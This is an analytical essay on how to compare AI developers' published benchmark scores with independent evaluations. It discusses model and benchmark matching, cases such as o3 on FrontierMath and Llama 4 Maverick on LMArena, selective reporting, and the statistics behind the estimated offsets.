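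The last entry is easy to overlook. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives the highest score the model achieved at any reasoning effort, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. Epoch AI also uses the highest score across settings when it computes its index of model capabilities. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If five effort settings work equally well and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will exceed the true value by 2.3 points on average. Comparing it with a single outside run would then tend to show a positive offset even if both parties ran the model in the same way.

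In practice many entries will be blank, especially on the developer's side. For the 180 combinations with both kinds of score, Reuel and colleagues checked whether the basic settings needed for a rerun, such as temperature and output limit, had been reported. Outside evaluators had reported 16.6% of them on average, and developers 0.0%. In the collection by Batzner and colleagues, 98% of results lack the name of the service that ran the model. Batzner and colleagues leave an unknown setting blank and record that it is unknown. Filling in a likely default would make a doubtful match look certain.

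### Matching models, benchmarks and methods

It makes sense to match models first, then benchmarks, then methods. If the two scores come from different models, matching the benchmark and method won't make them comparable, whereas a difference in method may be what the analyst wants to study.

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), which compares American and Chinese models, followed this order. It drew on 5,031 scores from Artificial Analysis, 353 from Epoch AI's mixed database, and 2,315 developer-reported scores collected by the website LLM Stats. These roughly 7,700 scores yielded 194 verified pairs, so only about one score in twenty ended up in a pair. Of more than 400 benchmarks, 15 had enough cross-checked data to be useful.

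*How We Built This* describes a matching process carried out mostly by a language model. The model first grouped the names of organisations, so that "Google", "DeepMind" and "Alphabet" counted as one developer. It then grouped the model names within each organisation and gave each match a confidence between 0 and 1. Matching "claude-3.5-sonnet" with "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is easy, but "Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024)" are harder because the names alone do not show whether they mean the same model. When the confidence was below 0.85, the pipeline asked the language model three more times, with more randomness each time. It accepted the match if all three answers agreed, and otherwise rejected it or passed it to a person. Benchmark names went through the same steps, which separated editions of the same test, such as the 2024 and 2025 editions of the mathematics competition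 AIME.

Three answers from one language model are not independent, so if the model wrongly treats two versions as the same, it may well repeat the mistake. Donahue lists the reliance on a single verifier, Gemini 3 Flash, among the project's limits. The extra check also covers only matches in which the model had low confidence, so it misses mistakes made with high confidence.

Reuel and colleagues measured how often such mistakes happen in their own system, which uses fixed rules and lists of known names. They randomly sampled 200 model names, 200 metric names and 200 benchmark names, and checked the matches by hand. The system was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If the three kinds of error were independent, about a third of records would contain at least one. The true share is probably smaller, since the sample gave rare names the same weight as common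 ones. An analyst with limited time should probably focus on checking benchmark names.

They also make another of the paper's findings hard to interpret. Of 181 groups in which several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric, 94 showed differences above a 5% threshold. GPT-5's scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, for example, range from 84.7% on LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis. Reuel and colleagues think differences in setup are the likely cause, but they acknowledge that their system can also create a disagreement by confusing two benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, they list "Llama 3.2" with 20.9% from one organisation and 61.8% from another. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two scores may be for different models.

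### Grading pairs and keeping the rejects

Donahue's last check is whether the two parties used the same prompting, scoring and tools. A pair is gold if model, benchmark and method all match, silver if one of them is uncertain, and bronze if the methods are known to differ. Donahue discards pairs with different models or benchmarks.

Gold pairs show whether developers and outsiders get the same result under the same conditions, and bronze pairs show how far apart the published numbers are for a reader who ignores the conditions. An average over all grades shows neither, so it is better to report the offset for each grade separately.

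Developers almost never publish their settings, so an analyst can rarely confirm that the methods behind a gold pair match. Where this information was missing, Donahue relied on the language model's judgement. A stricter rule would class every such pair as silver, which might leave hardly any gold pairs.

Analysts should keep the pairs they reject and record the reason for each rejection, so that others can check whether the rules favoured one side. Batzner and colleagues apply a similar principle to single scores. When a score is corrected, they add a new record and keep the old one, marked as superseded or retracted. When two valid scores conflict, they keep both.

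Donahue also flags a pair as an outlier if its offset is more than three standard deviations from the average for its benchmark. This rule is meant to catch data-entry errors, but it cannot flag anything on a benchmark with ten pairs or fewer. Among n values, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. For ten values, that limit is 2.85. Spread over 15 benchmarks, 194 pairs would average about 13 each, so the rule probably has no effect on several of them. Donahue's own audit of the project found 27 methodological problems. The serious ones include arbitrary outlier thresholds and a bias towards reasoning models in the choice of variant.

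Even a few false pairs can distort the average. False offsets of around 15 points do occur, and ten pairs with an offset of +15 would raise the average of 194 pairs by 0.8 points, a noticeable part of the +5.0 that Donahue estimates.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, its research chief, Mark Chen, said the model scored over 25% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI released a model called o3 the following April. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April, in which o3 scored about 10%. If these scores formed a pair, the offset would be about +15 percentage points.

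But the scores were for different models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed this and said the released o3 could not use as much compute as the December preview. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, as saying that the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general.

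ARC Prize had tested both models on the same set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which gives some idea of how much the change mattered:

| Model and compute setting | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| December preview, high | 88% |
| December preview, low | 76% |
| Released o3, medium | 53% |
| Released o3, low | 41% |

The same evaluator tested the preview and the released model, and their scores differ by at least 23 points. This gap may overstate the effect on FrontierMath, because the preview was trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and OpenAI did not train the released model on it directly.

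Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's: OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, allowed more compute, or used an earlier set of 180 problems, where Epoch AI used 290. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's tests and could not say which reason applied. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If all 180 were also in the larger set, the same performance would give at least 45 out of 290, or 16%, even if the model failed every added problem. The change of problems could therefore explain at most about 9 of the 15 points, and probably explains much less.

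OpenAI's December results also included a lower score for o3, which BusinessGhana says matched Epoch AI's. The offset is therefore about +15 or about zero, depending on which of OpenAI's two scores an analyst uses. A good record would include both scores, with the compute setting for each if OpenAI had stated it.

This pair fails the first step of Donahue's rules, so it is not evidence that OpenAI measured its preview badly. People who expected the released o3 to solve a quarter of the problems still had reason to complain, but their complaint is that OpenAI used one name for both the preview it announced and the model it later sold.

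### Meta's Llama 4 Maverick

A similar confusion arose in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version". In a later statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena called this version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. When LMArena tested the version that Meta had released, it ranked about 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

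LMArena produced both results, so this was not a disagreement between evaluators. The false offset appears only if someone files both under "Llama 4 Maverick". The experimental model's full name was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and the released model's was "Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct". Matching programs often strip endings like these to group variants of a name. Reuel and colleagues keep their list of removable endings short to avoid merging different models.

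In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. But the problem may have extended beyond LMArena. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single version of Llama 4 produced all of Meta's launch scores, and an analyst would have to identify the version used for each benchmark. Some scores may be unaffected, since Meta's figure for Maverick on GPQA Diamond was within sampling error of Epoch AI's.

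### Leaving out some of the tasks

Evaluators often run fewer than the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because some tasks do not work on their computers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models, and Epoch AI uses 484.

It is easy to work out how much this can matter. Suppose an evaluator leaves out k of N tasks, and the model would score r on the tasks that remain and x on those left out. Then

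score on the remaining tasks − score on all tasks = (k/N) × (r − x)

For Epoch AI's 16 missing tasks, k/N is 3.2%. A model's score would be 3.2 points too high only if it solved every remaining task and none of the missing ones. The largest possible effect is 4.6 points for OpenAI's selection and 2.2 for Anthropic's. Real effects should be much smaller. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 Mini's score on the public leaderboard would fall from 59.9% to 59.8% without the 16 tasks. Models had also solved 11 of the 16 at least once, so most of them aren't impossible. A pair with 484 tasks on one side and 500 on the other is therefore good enough to keep for most purposes.

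The formula is much less reassuring when many tasks are missing and they are unusually hard. At high reasoning effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of ARC Prize's 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were right. If the missing answers count as wrong, the score is 30%. ARC Prize noticed that accuracy was highest on the puzzles answered first, and that weaker settings also tended to fail on the puzzles left unanswered. It left the result off its leaderboard.

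Two evaluations can have the same number of tasks but use different ones. Batzner and colleagues reran some published evaluations with the original recipe, but on one benchmark it selected different examples because a data-processing program had changed the order of the rows. They found the difference by comparing the individual questions, which is possible only if both parties keep a list of them.

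### Scores that change after publication

Analysts should save a copy of every page they use, because published figures can change. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it published its announcement shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it, and published it again later that afternoon. Forlini, a reporter at *Fortune*, compared copies from an internet archive and found that five metrics had changed by the sixth copy. Some changed again the next day.

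| Score on OpenAI's page | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (OpenAI's version) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

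The other two changes were smaller. Astra's score on a coding benchmark rose from 57.7% to 57.9%, and two of Anthropic's models gained one to two points on a medical benchmark.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the model checkpoint, the scaffold and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of the performance available to users. This explanation is plausible for most of the changes. The latest version of FrontierMath Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, going by Epoch AI's description, so Fable 5.1's three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. But a few points is a large change for a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which halved and then doubled again within about a day. OpenAI said the higher ExploitBench score reflected a reasoning level customers could not buy, and that it was looking into restoring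 the old figure.

The changes did not all favour OpenAI. Astra's own capability scores hardly changed, and most of the large changes were in the scores of the models listed beside it. Anthropic did not report those figures for its models, so an analyst should not treat them as developer scores. According to Forlini, companies usually take such figures from published leaderboards.

Third-party scores also change. Epoch AI increased the token budget for FrontierMath tenfold in November 2025, and in January 2026 it corrected two Tier 4 problems and adjusted the scores of the affected models. In February it upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified, which raised scores significantly. In June it released a new version of FrontierMath with corrections to 42% of the problems. Epoch AI lists such changes with dates and version numbers, so an analyst can tell which procedure produced each score.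 Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that developers should likewise explain what changed when they revise a score.

Until they do, an analyst can save each page with the time it was retrieved, enter every revision as a new record, and decide beforehand which version to use, such as the one online a week after launch. The dates also show whether a developer revised its score after seeing the outside result, in which case the two scores may no longer be independent.

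### Scores that developers do not publish

Only published scores can be matched. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) assembled public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found only 23.3% of the possible combinations. Developers choose what to report, so the gaps are not random and may bias the comparison.

Statisticians distinguish data missing for unrelated reasons from data missing because of their own values. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates an extreme case of the second kind by hiding only the wrong answers to certain questions, which makes any average of the remaining answers too high. A developer that withholds its poor scores biases the published record in the same way, but less severely.

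Withholding scores creates no offset if the published ones are accurate. But scores contain random error, and a developer usually decides which to publish after seeing them. Suppose a model is exactly as good as its rival on many benchmarks, each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the developer publishes only the scores that beat the rival's true level. The published scores will be 1.6 points too high on average. An outside evaluator who reruns the same benchmarks will find a positive offset of that size, even though the developer measured every benchmark without bias.

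Choosing among versions of a model works the same way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that LMArena let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

A score may be missing for reasons other than weak performance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The strongest models already score above 90 on MMLU, so it no longer separates them well. Developers may also skip a benchmark because it is expensive to run.

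*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested for strategic reporting by comparing nine benchmarks on which leading developers report scores with ten on which they do not. If developers were tuning their models to the reported benchmarks or publishing only flattering results, models should look more capable on those benchmarks. The difference was not statistically significant. However, the test was coarse because it counted a benchmark as reported if a leading developer had published even one score on it. It could easily miss a developer that publishes a score on a benchmark for one model but not for the next.

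Outside evaluators also choose what to test, so a pair exists only where both parties chose the same model and benchmark. In *Coding claims vs hard evidence*, LLM Stats counts 193 models with developer-reported coding scores and 89 with stronger evidence, but only 49 with both. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, where a model carries out long tasks with tools, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Agentic scores depend heavily on the scaffold, so the missing pairs may well be those with the largest offsets.

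The average offset between developer and third-party scores describes only the models and benchmarks that both sides chose to test, and analysts can't safely extend it to the rest by calculation alone. They can at least make the gaps visible by listing, for each new model, the benchmarks that the developer reported for its previous model and marking those it no longer reports. An outside evaluator could then run the missing benchmarks first.

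## Estimating the offset and testing whether it is real

Two projects have estimated the average offset, with very different results. Epoch AI's eight pairs on GPQA Diamond average about +0.7 percentage points, which is within sampling error of zero. Donahue's 194 pairs on 15 benchmarks average +5.0 points, with a 95% interval of 3.51 to 6.55. Competing models are often less than 5 points apart, so a 5-point offset could reverse a ranking that mixes developers' scores with third-party ones, whereas a 0.7-point offset would rarely matter.

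To judge the two estimates, we need to know how much an offset varies by chance and how to average offsets that are not independent.

### Sampling error in a single offset

Even if two parties test a model in exactly the same way, their scores will differ a little. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, traces the random error in a score to the choice of questions and to the model's answers, since a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. For n questions with K answers to each, the standard error is

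SE² = (V + S/K) / n

V is the variance across questions of the model's chance of answering correctly. S is the variance of its answers to a single question, averaged over questions. Extra attempts reduce S/K but don't change V.

If the developer and the outside evaluator drew different questions, the offset would contain both errors in full:

SE(offset)² = SE₁² + SE₂²

Normally they use the same questions. A set that happens to be hard for the model then lowers both scores, and part of the error cancels in the subtraction:

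SE(offset)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂

Here r is the question-by-question correlation between the two parties' results. If both standard errors are 3 points and r is 0.8, the standard error of the offset is 1.9 points, compared with 4.2 if r were 0.

Miller wrote this formula for comparing two different models, which agree only partly on which questions are hard. A developer and an outside evaluator run the same model. If their setups are also equivalent, the model has the same chance of answering each question correctly in both tests, and V drops out completely:

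SE(offset)² = (S/K₁ + S/K₂) / n

The saving can be large. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, which makes V = 1/12 and S = 1/6. With 198 questions, these are the smallest true offsets that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time (2.8 times the standard error):

| Runs by each party | Different questions | Same questions |
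|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 points | 11.5 points |
| 10 | 8.9 points | 3.6 points |

For two different models on the same 198 questions, Miller gives 13.2 points with one run each and 7.5 points with ten runs each. A small error in subtracting the covariance makes both figures slightly too large. The correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both kinds of error on real benchmarks, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per question, the error from the answers was usually larger than the error from the questions after pairing, so averaging over several runs helps a great deal. On HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, pairing and averaging together cut the smallest statistically significant difference between typical models from 11 points to 2–4 points.

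The choice of questions matters little for an offset if the aim is to find out whether two parties get the same result on one benchmark. It matters more if their setups differ, because a better scaffold may help on some questions and not others, and the offset could then be different on a new set of questions.

Analysts rarely know r, because developers seldom publish their results question by question. Without it, the formula for different questions gives an upper limit on the offset's standard error if the parties' stated standard errors are right, but these are often too small. Some benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text, which carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. When Miller allowed for this on the reading test DROP, the standard error tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in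 Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, an offset that looks two standard errors from zero is only one standard error away. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates standard errors for paired and grouped questions from question-level results.

### Offsets near the top of the scale

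When there are many pairs, a useful first step is to plot each offset against the average of its two scores. This makes it easy to see whether a few extreme pairs are responsible for the mean offset and whether the offset changes with the level of the scores. Medical researchers use these plots, called Bland-Altman plots, to compare measuring devices. They usually add lines at the mean offset and at 1.96 standard deviations on either side of it. If the offsets are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them should fall between the outer lines.

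Using the developer's score instead of the average on the horizontal axis would create a slope even if the developer had no bias. A score that is too high by chance would move its point both right and up, so high scores would seem to have high offsets.

Offsets in percentage points should shrink as scores approach 100%. If an outside evaluator measures a model at 97%, the developer's score can be at most 3 points higher. Offsets in log-odds have no such ceiling. If a developer's score were always 0.25 higher in log-odds, the offset in percentage points would be 6.2 when the outside score is 50%, 2.0 when it is 90% and 0.6 when it is 97%. The average offset in points would then depend on how many easy benchmarks the analyst included, even though the log-odds offset was the same on every benchmark.

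For example, among Epoch AI's pairs, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has an offset of +2.8 points at a score of about 68%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has one of +1.6 points at about 86%. Both offsets are 0.13 in log-odds.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, handle the ceiling by fitting a separate S-shaped curve for each benchmark:

expected score = Φ(a × (θ − b))

θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends, so the same difference in ability produces a large difference in scores on a benchmark of medium difficulty and hardly any on one that is too easy. An analyst could use such curves to express offsets in units of ability, although Lin and Lin use them to rank models.

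Log-odds have drawbacks too. They are undefined at 0 and 100%, so analysts usually add half a right answer and half a wrong one. They also magnify small differences near the ceiling. On 198 questions, the step from 196 right answers to 197 is about 35 times as large as the step from 99 to 100. Standard errors also grow near the ceiling, so an analysis in log-odds has to weight the pairs by their precision. Few readers have a feel for log-odds, so it is sensible to report the result in percentage points as well.

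### Averaging pairs that are not independent

The usual standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs. This is correct only if the pairs are independent, which pairs of AI scores seldom are. If an evaluator's API cuts off a model's replies, every pair with that model and evaluator is affected. A developer that reports its best of several runs will probably do so on many benchmarks. The same measurement can also enter the data several times when reports copy scores from one another. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that 22 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models had copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports.

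As with evaluators who share software, a correlation of ρ within groups of m related pairs multiplies the variance of the average by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Donahue's 194 pairs average about 13 per benchmark. If offsets on the same benchmark had a correlation of 0.2, the factor would be 3.4, and the 194 pairs would carry about as much information as 57 independent pairs.

A mixed model can handle several kinds of grouping at once. It describes each offset as a sum:

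offset = μ + benchmark + developer + model + evaluator + remainder

μ is the average offset. The benchmark term is a departure from μ that all pairs on that benchmark share, and the other named terms work in the same way. The analyst treats each set of departures as random, like the laboratories' biases in a random-effects mean, and estimates its standard deviation. The remainder contains sampling error and whatever else is peculiar to one pair. From this, the analyst gets a more honest standard error for μ and can see whether offsets vary more between developers or between benchmarks.

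The model also reduces the risk of singling out a developer on thin evidence. Suppose the overall average is +5, developers' true averages have a standard deviation of 3 points, and single pairs scatter around them with a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer with two pairs that average +12 would get an estimate of only +6.1, because two pairs could easily average that high by chance. With 40 pairs at the same average, the estimate would be +10.5.

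No statistical model can make up for missing overlap in the data. If one evaluator supplied every outside score, μ would include that evaluator's own bias. Donahue's data are close to this case because Artificial Analysis supplied nearly all the outside scores used in the matching. To separate the evaluators' effects, several of them would have to score the same models on the same benchmarks.

### Epoch AI's eight pairs on GPQA Diamond

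For each developer, Epoch AI took the best-performing model it had tested itself and compared the published GPQA Diamond score with its own.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
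| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each offset by its standard error and found no significant difference for any model, with p-values from 0.32 to 0.95. But these tests could detect only large offsets. An offset was significant at the 5% level only if it exceeded 3.9 points for Grok 4, or 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. For six of the eight models, the test had a more than 50% chance of missing a true offset of 5 points.

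Pooling the pairs gives a much more precise estimate. When each pair is weighted by one over its squared standard error, the average offset is +0.7 points, with a 95% interval of −1.1 to +2.5. An average offset of 5 points is therefore very unlikely for models like these on this benchmark. Without Mistral's score, which did not come from the developer, the average is +1.1, with an interval of −0.8 to +3.0.

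The offsets vary less than they should if Epoch AI's standard errors describe their random error. Cochran's Q, the measure of scatter used for comparing laboratories, would then be about 7 for eight pairs, but it is 2.5. Without Mistral, Q is 0.8 where about 6 would be normal, and chance would produce a value that low less than 1% of the time.

The likely reason is that both parties used the same questions. The choice of 198 questions would by itself produce standard errors of about 2 to 3 points, and this error largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Random error in the developers' scores, which Epoch AI's test ignored, should have made the offsets scatter more, but the cancellation evidently had a larger effect. Evaluators may also check their own setup for faults when their score is far from the developer's but not when the scores agree, though there is no sign that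 this happened here. It would reduce the scatter and also pull the average offset towards zero.

We can avoid relying on Epoch AI's standard errors by estimating the uncertainty from the scatter of the offsets themselves, as an ordinary paired t-test does. This makes the intervals narrower:

| Pairs | Source of the uncertainty | Average offset | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
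| All eight | Epoch AI's standard errors | +0.7 | −1.1 to +2.5 | −0.8 to +2.2 |
| Without Mistral | Epoch AI's standard errors | +1.1 | −0.8 to +3.0 | −0.5 to +2.7 |
| All eight | Scatter of the offsets | +0.7 | −0.7 to +2.0 | −0.4 to +1.8 |
| Without Mistral | Scatter of the offsets | +1.1 | +0.2 to +2.1 | +0.4 to +1.9 |

In the last row, the developers' scores are significantly higher than Epoch AI's (p = 0.02). There is a good reason for leaving Mistral out, unrelated to its having the lowest offset. Still, a result that appears only after removing one of eight pairs is fragile. These data are probably best read as weak evidence that developers report about one point more than Epoch AI measures on GPQA Diamond.

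### Testing for agreement

Epoch AI concluded from its tests that systematic over-estimation is rare. A non-significant difference does not by itself support this, because a noisy enough test will almost never detect a difference. To show that two sets of scores agree, an analyst needs an equivalence test, which treats the scores as different unless the data rule out a meaningful difference.

The analyst first chooses a margin m, the largest average offset that would not matter in practice. The analyst then runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one of the hypothesis that the true offset is +m or more and the other of the hypothesis that it is −m or less. If both tests reject their hypotheses at the 5% level, the scores are equivalent within ±m. This happens exactly when the 90% interval for the offset lies entirely between −m and +m.

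With Epoch AI's standard errors, the 90% interval for the offset across all eight pairs is −0.8 to +2.2 points, so the scores are equivalent within ±3 points but not within ±2. If the uncertainty is estimated from the scatter instead, they are equivalent within ±2, whether or not Mistral is included. With this estimate, the offset for the seven pairs without Mistral is significantly different from zero but reliably smaller than 2 points.

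The equivalence margin should depend on how people use the scores. The developers' scores for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lie within 1.8 points of one another, so a margin of ±2 points is too wide for ranking these three models, though it is narrow enough for deciding whether a model is closer to 70% or to 85%.

Evaluators have to fix the equivalence margin before they see the data, because a small change to it can reverse the result. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) averaged the signed bias scores from several audit tools for four American and five Chinese models, and found the two groups equivalent within ±0.1 (p = 0.044). According to the paper, a slightly tighter margin would have left equivalence unproved. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets its margins in advance and, as a check, runs the whole procedure on two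 samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. An outside evaluator could do the same by splitting its own runs of a model into two halves, where finding an offset would indicate a problem with the method.

### Donahue's 194 pairs

Donahue's interval of 3.51 to 6.55 is well above zero, but it is valid only if the set of pairs is sound. It may also be too narrow if it was calculated as though the pairs were independent. If offsets on the same benchmark had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would widen to about 2.2 to 7.8, and it would reach zero only at a correlation of about 0.8. Correlation within benchmarks is therefore unlikely to account for the positive average, although correlation within models and developers would add some uncertainty.

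If the pairs are independent, an interval this wide also implies that the offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points across pairs. Sampling errors of 3 or 4 points per pair would account for only about a tenth of this variance. The rest is comparable to the dark uncertainty between laboratories, and it must come from differences in setup or model version, wrong matches, or something else that varies from pair to pair.

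This variation matters more than the average to a reader looking at one score. If Donahue's offsets were normally distributed, 95% of them would lie between about −16 and +26 points. The corresponding range for Epoch AI's eight pairs is −2.6 to +3.9. Subtracting 5 points from a developer's score would do little to improve it if the offset could be anywhere in Donahue's range.

The distribution also has a longer tail of large positive offsets. Donahue takes this skew, together with the positive average, as confirmation of "systematic over-reporting". But we would equally expect skew if most pairs agreed well and a minority compared different setups or different versions of a model. In that case, the average of +5.0 would describe neither group. The median offset for each grade of match would help distinguish between these explanations.

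The example on the methodology page adds to the doubt. *How We Built This* presents MiMo-V2-Flash's +0.2 offset on GPQA Diamond as typical of the average bias, but that average is +5.0, 25 times as large. The example may be typical of the pairs that match well.

### American and Chinese developers

Donahue found no significant difference between the offsets of American and Chinese developers and concluded that neither region is "uniquely untrustworthy". The project's main page gives a p-value of 0.29, while *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 0.13 from a Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks rather than averages. The two figures may come from different tests or different versions of the data, as the pages also give slightly different numbers of models (447 and 449).

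A p-value of 0.29 does not show that the regions are alike. If the 194 pairs were split evenly between American and Chinese models, with a standard deviation of 11 points, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 4.3 points, which is almost as large as the average offset. On the same assumptions, a p-value of 0.29 would correspond to an observed difference of about 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.7. One region's developers could have twice the offset of the other's and the test could miss it.

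Another of Donahue's claims is hard to reconcile with equal offsets. The project estimates the capability gap between the two countries in several ways, and the smallest estimate, 1.4%, uses only outside scores. Donahue says it is the smallest because it filters out the inflation in developers' scores. But if developers in both countries inflated their scores equally, removing the inflation should leave the gap about the same. The largest estimate, 6.8%, comes from Artificial Analysis's index, which is based on the company's own tests, so developers' inflation is unlikely to explain the difference between the two estimates.

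### Why the two estimates differ

If the true averages were equal, a difference as large as the one between +0.7 and +5.0 would arise only about once in a hundred times, even with the wider interval for Donahue's average. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and the projects must have measured different things.

The two projects used different benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the choice of prompt makes little difference on GPQA Diamond, but that the scaffold matters a great deal on coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified. A collection that includes such coding benchmarks should therefore have larger offsets. Comparing the two projects on GPQA Diamond alone would test this directly. MiMo-V2-Flash's offset of +0.2 fits Epoch AI's result, but it is only one pair of measurements.

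The ceiling can explain a small part of the difference, because several of Epoch AI's models score above 80%. If Donahue's pairs average around 60%, a 5-point offset there is about 0.21 in log-odds. The same log-odds offset would be about 3.7 points for Epoch AI's eight models, still well above the upper limit of 2.5.

Unmatched methods could explain much more. Donahue accepts pairs whose methods are known to differ, and methods may differ even in the best-graded pairs. If seven pairs in ten had an average offset of +0.7 and the other three averaged +15, the overall average would be +5.0. Such a mixture would also produce the long upper tail. An analyst could test this explanation by estimating the offset separately for each grade. If the best-graded pairs averaged near +1, the two projects would agree, and most of the +5.0 would reflect differences in how people run the benchmarks.

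The effect of the choice of variants is harder to assess. Donahue's audit found a bias towards reasoning models, which could make the estimated offset too high or too low. It would be too high if the pipeline paired a developer's score for a reasoning variant with an outside score for the ordinary one, and too low if it did the reverse. Checking this requires going back to the individual pairs. Epoch AI's selection of each developer's best model had a different weakness. Everyone is likely to test those models most carefully, so the offset for weaker models may be larger.

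Finally, the projects used different outside evaluators. If Artificial Analysis elicits less capability from models than Epoch AI does, Donahue would find a larger offset even if developers reported every score honestly. Comparing the two evaluators' scores on models and benchmarks that both have tested would test this.

Unmatched methods and the mix of benchmarks seem the most likely of these explanations. They probably work together, because methods differ most on benchmarks that need a scaffold. Neither average should be used to correct a score on a benchmark not included in its data.

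### Other estimates from 2025 and 2026

No other published figure is a direct rival to these two, but several bear on the direction or size of the offset.

Reuel and colleagues found differences above 5% in about half of their groups of scores, but this result doesn't show their direction, and the threshold makes no allowance for sampling error. In Miller's example, two single runs of the same model on 198 questions would differ by more than 5 points 22% of the time. The share of differences above 5% also depends heavily on what is counted. Reuel and colleagues put it at 7.2% among all combinations of model and benchmark with more than one reporting party.

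LLM Stats' *Benchmaxxed AI Models* compares developers' coding scores for 49 models with independent evidence, including other benchmarks and users' votes. The correlation is 0.79, so models with high developer scores tend to do well on the independent evidence too. But the correlation would be the same if every developer added 20 points to its scores, so it cannot reveal a general offset. LLM Stats also measures each model's gap from a line fitted to all the models, but these gaps average about zero by construction, so they cannot reveal a general offset either.

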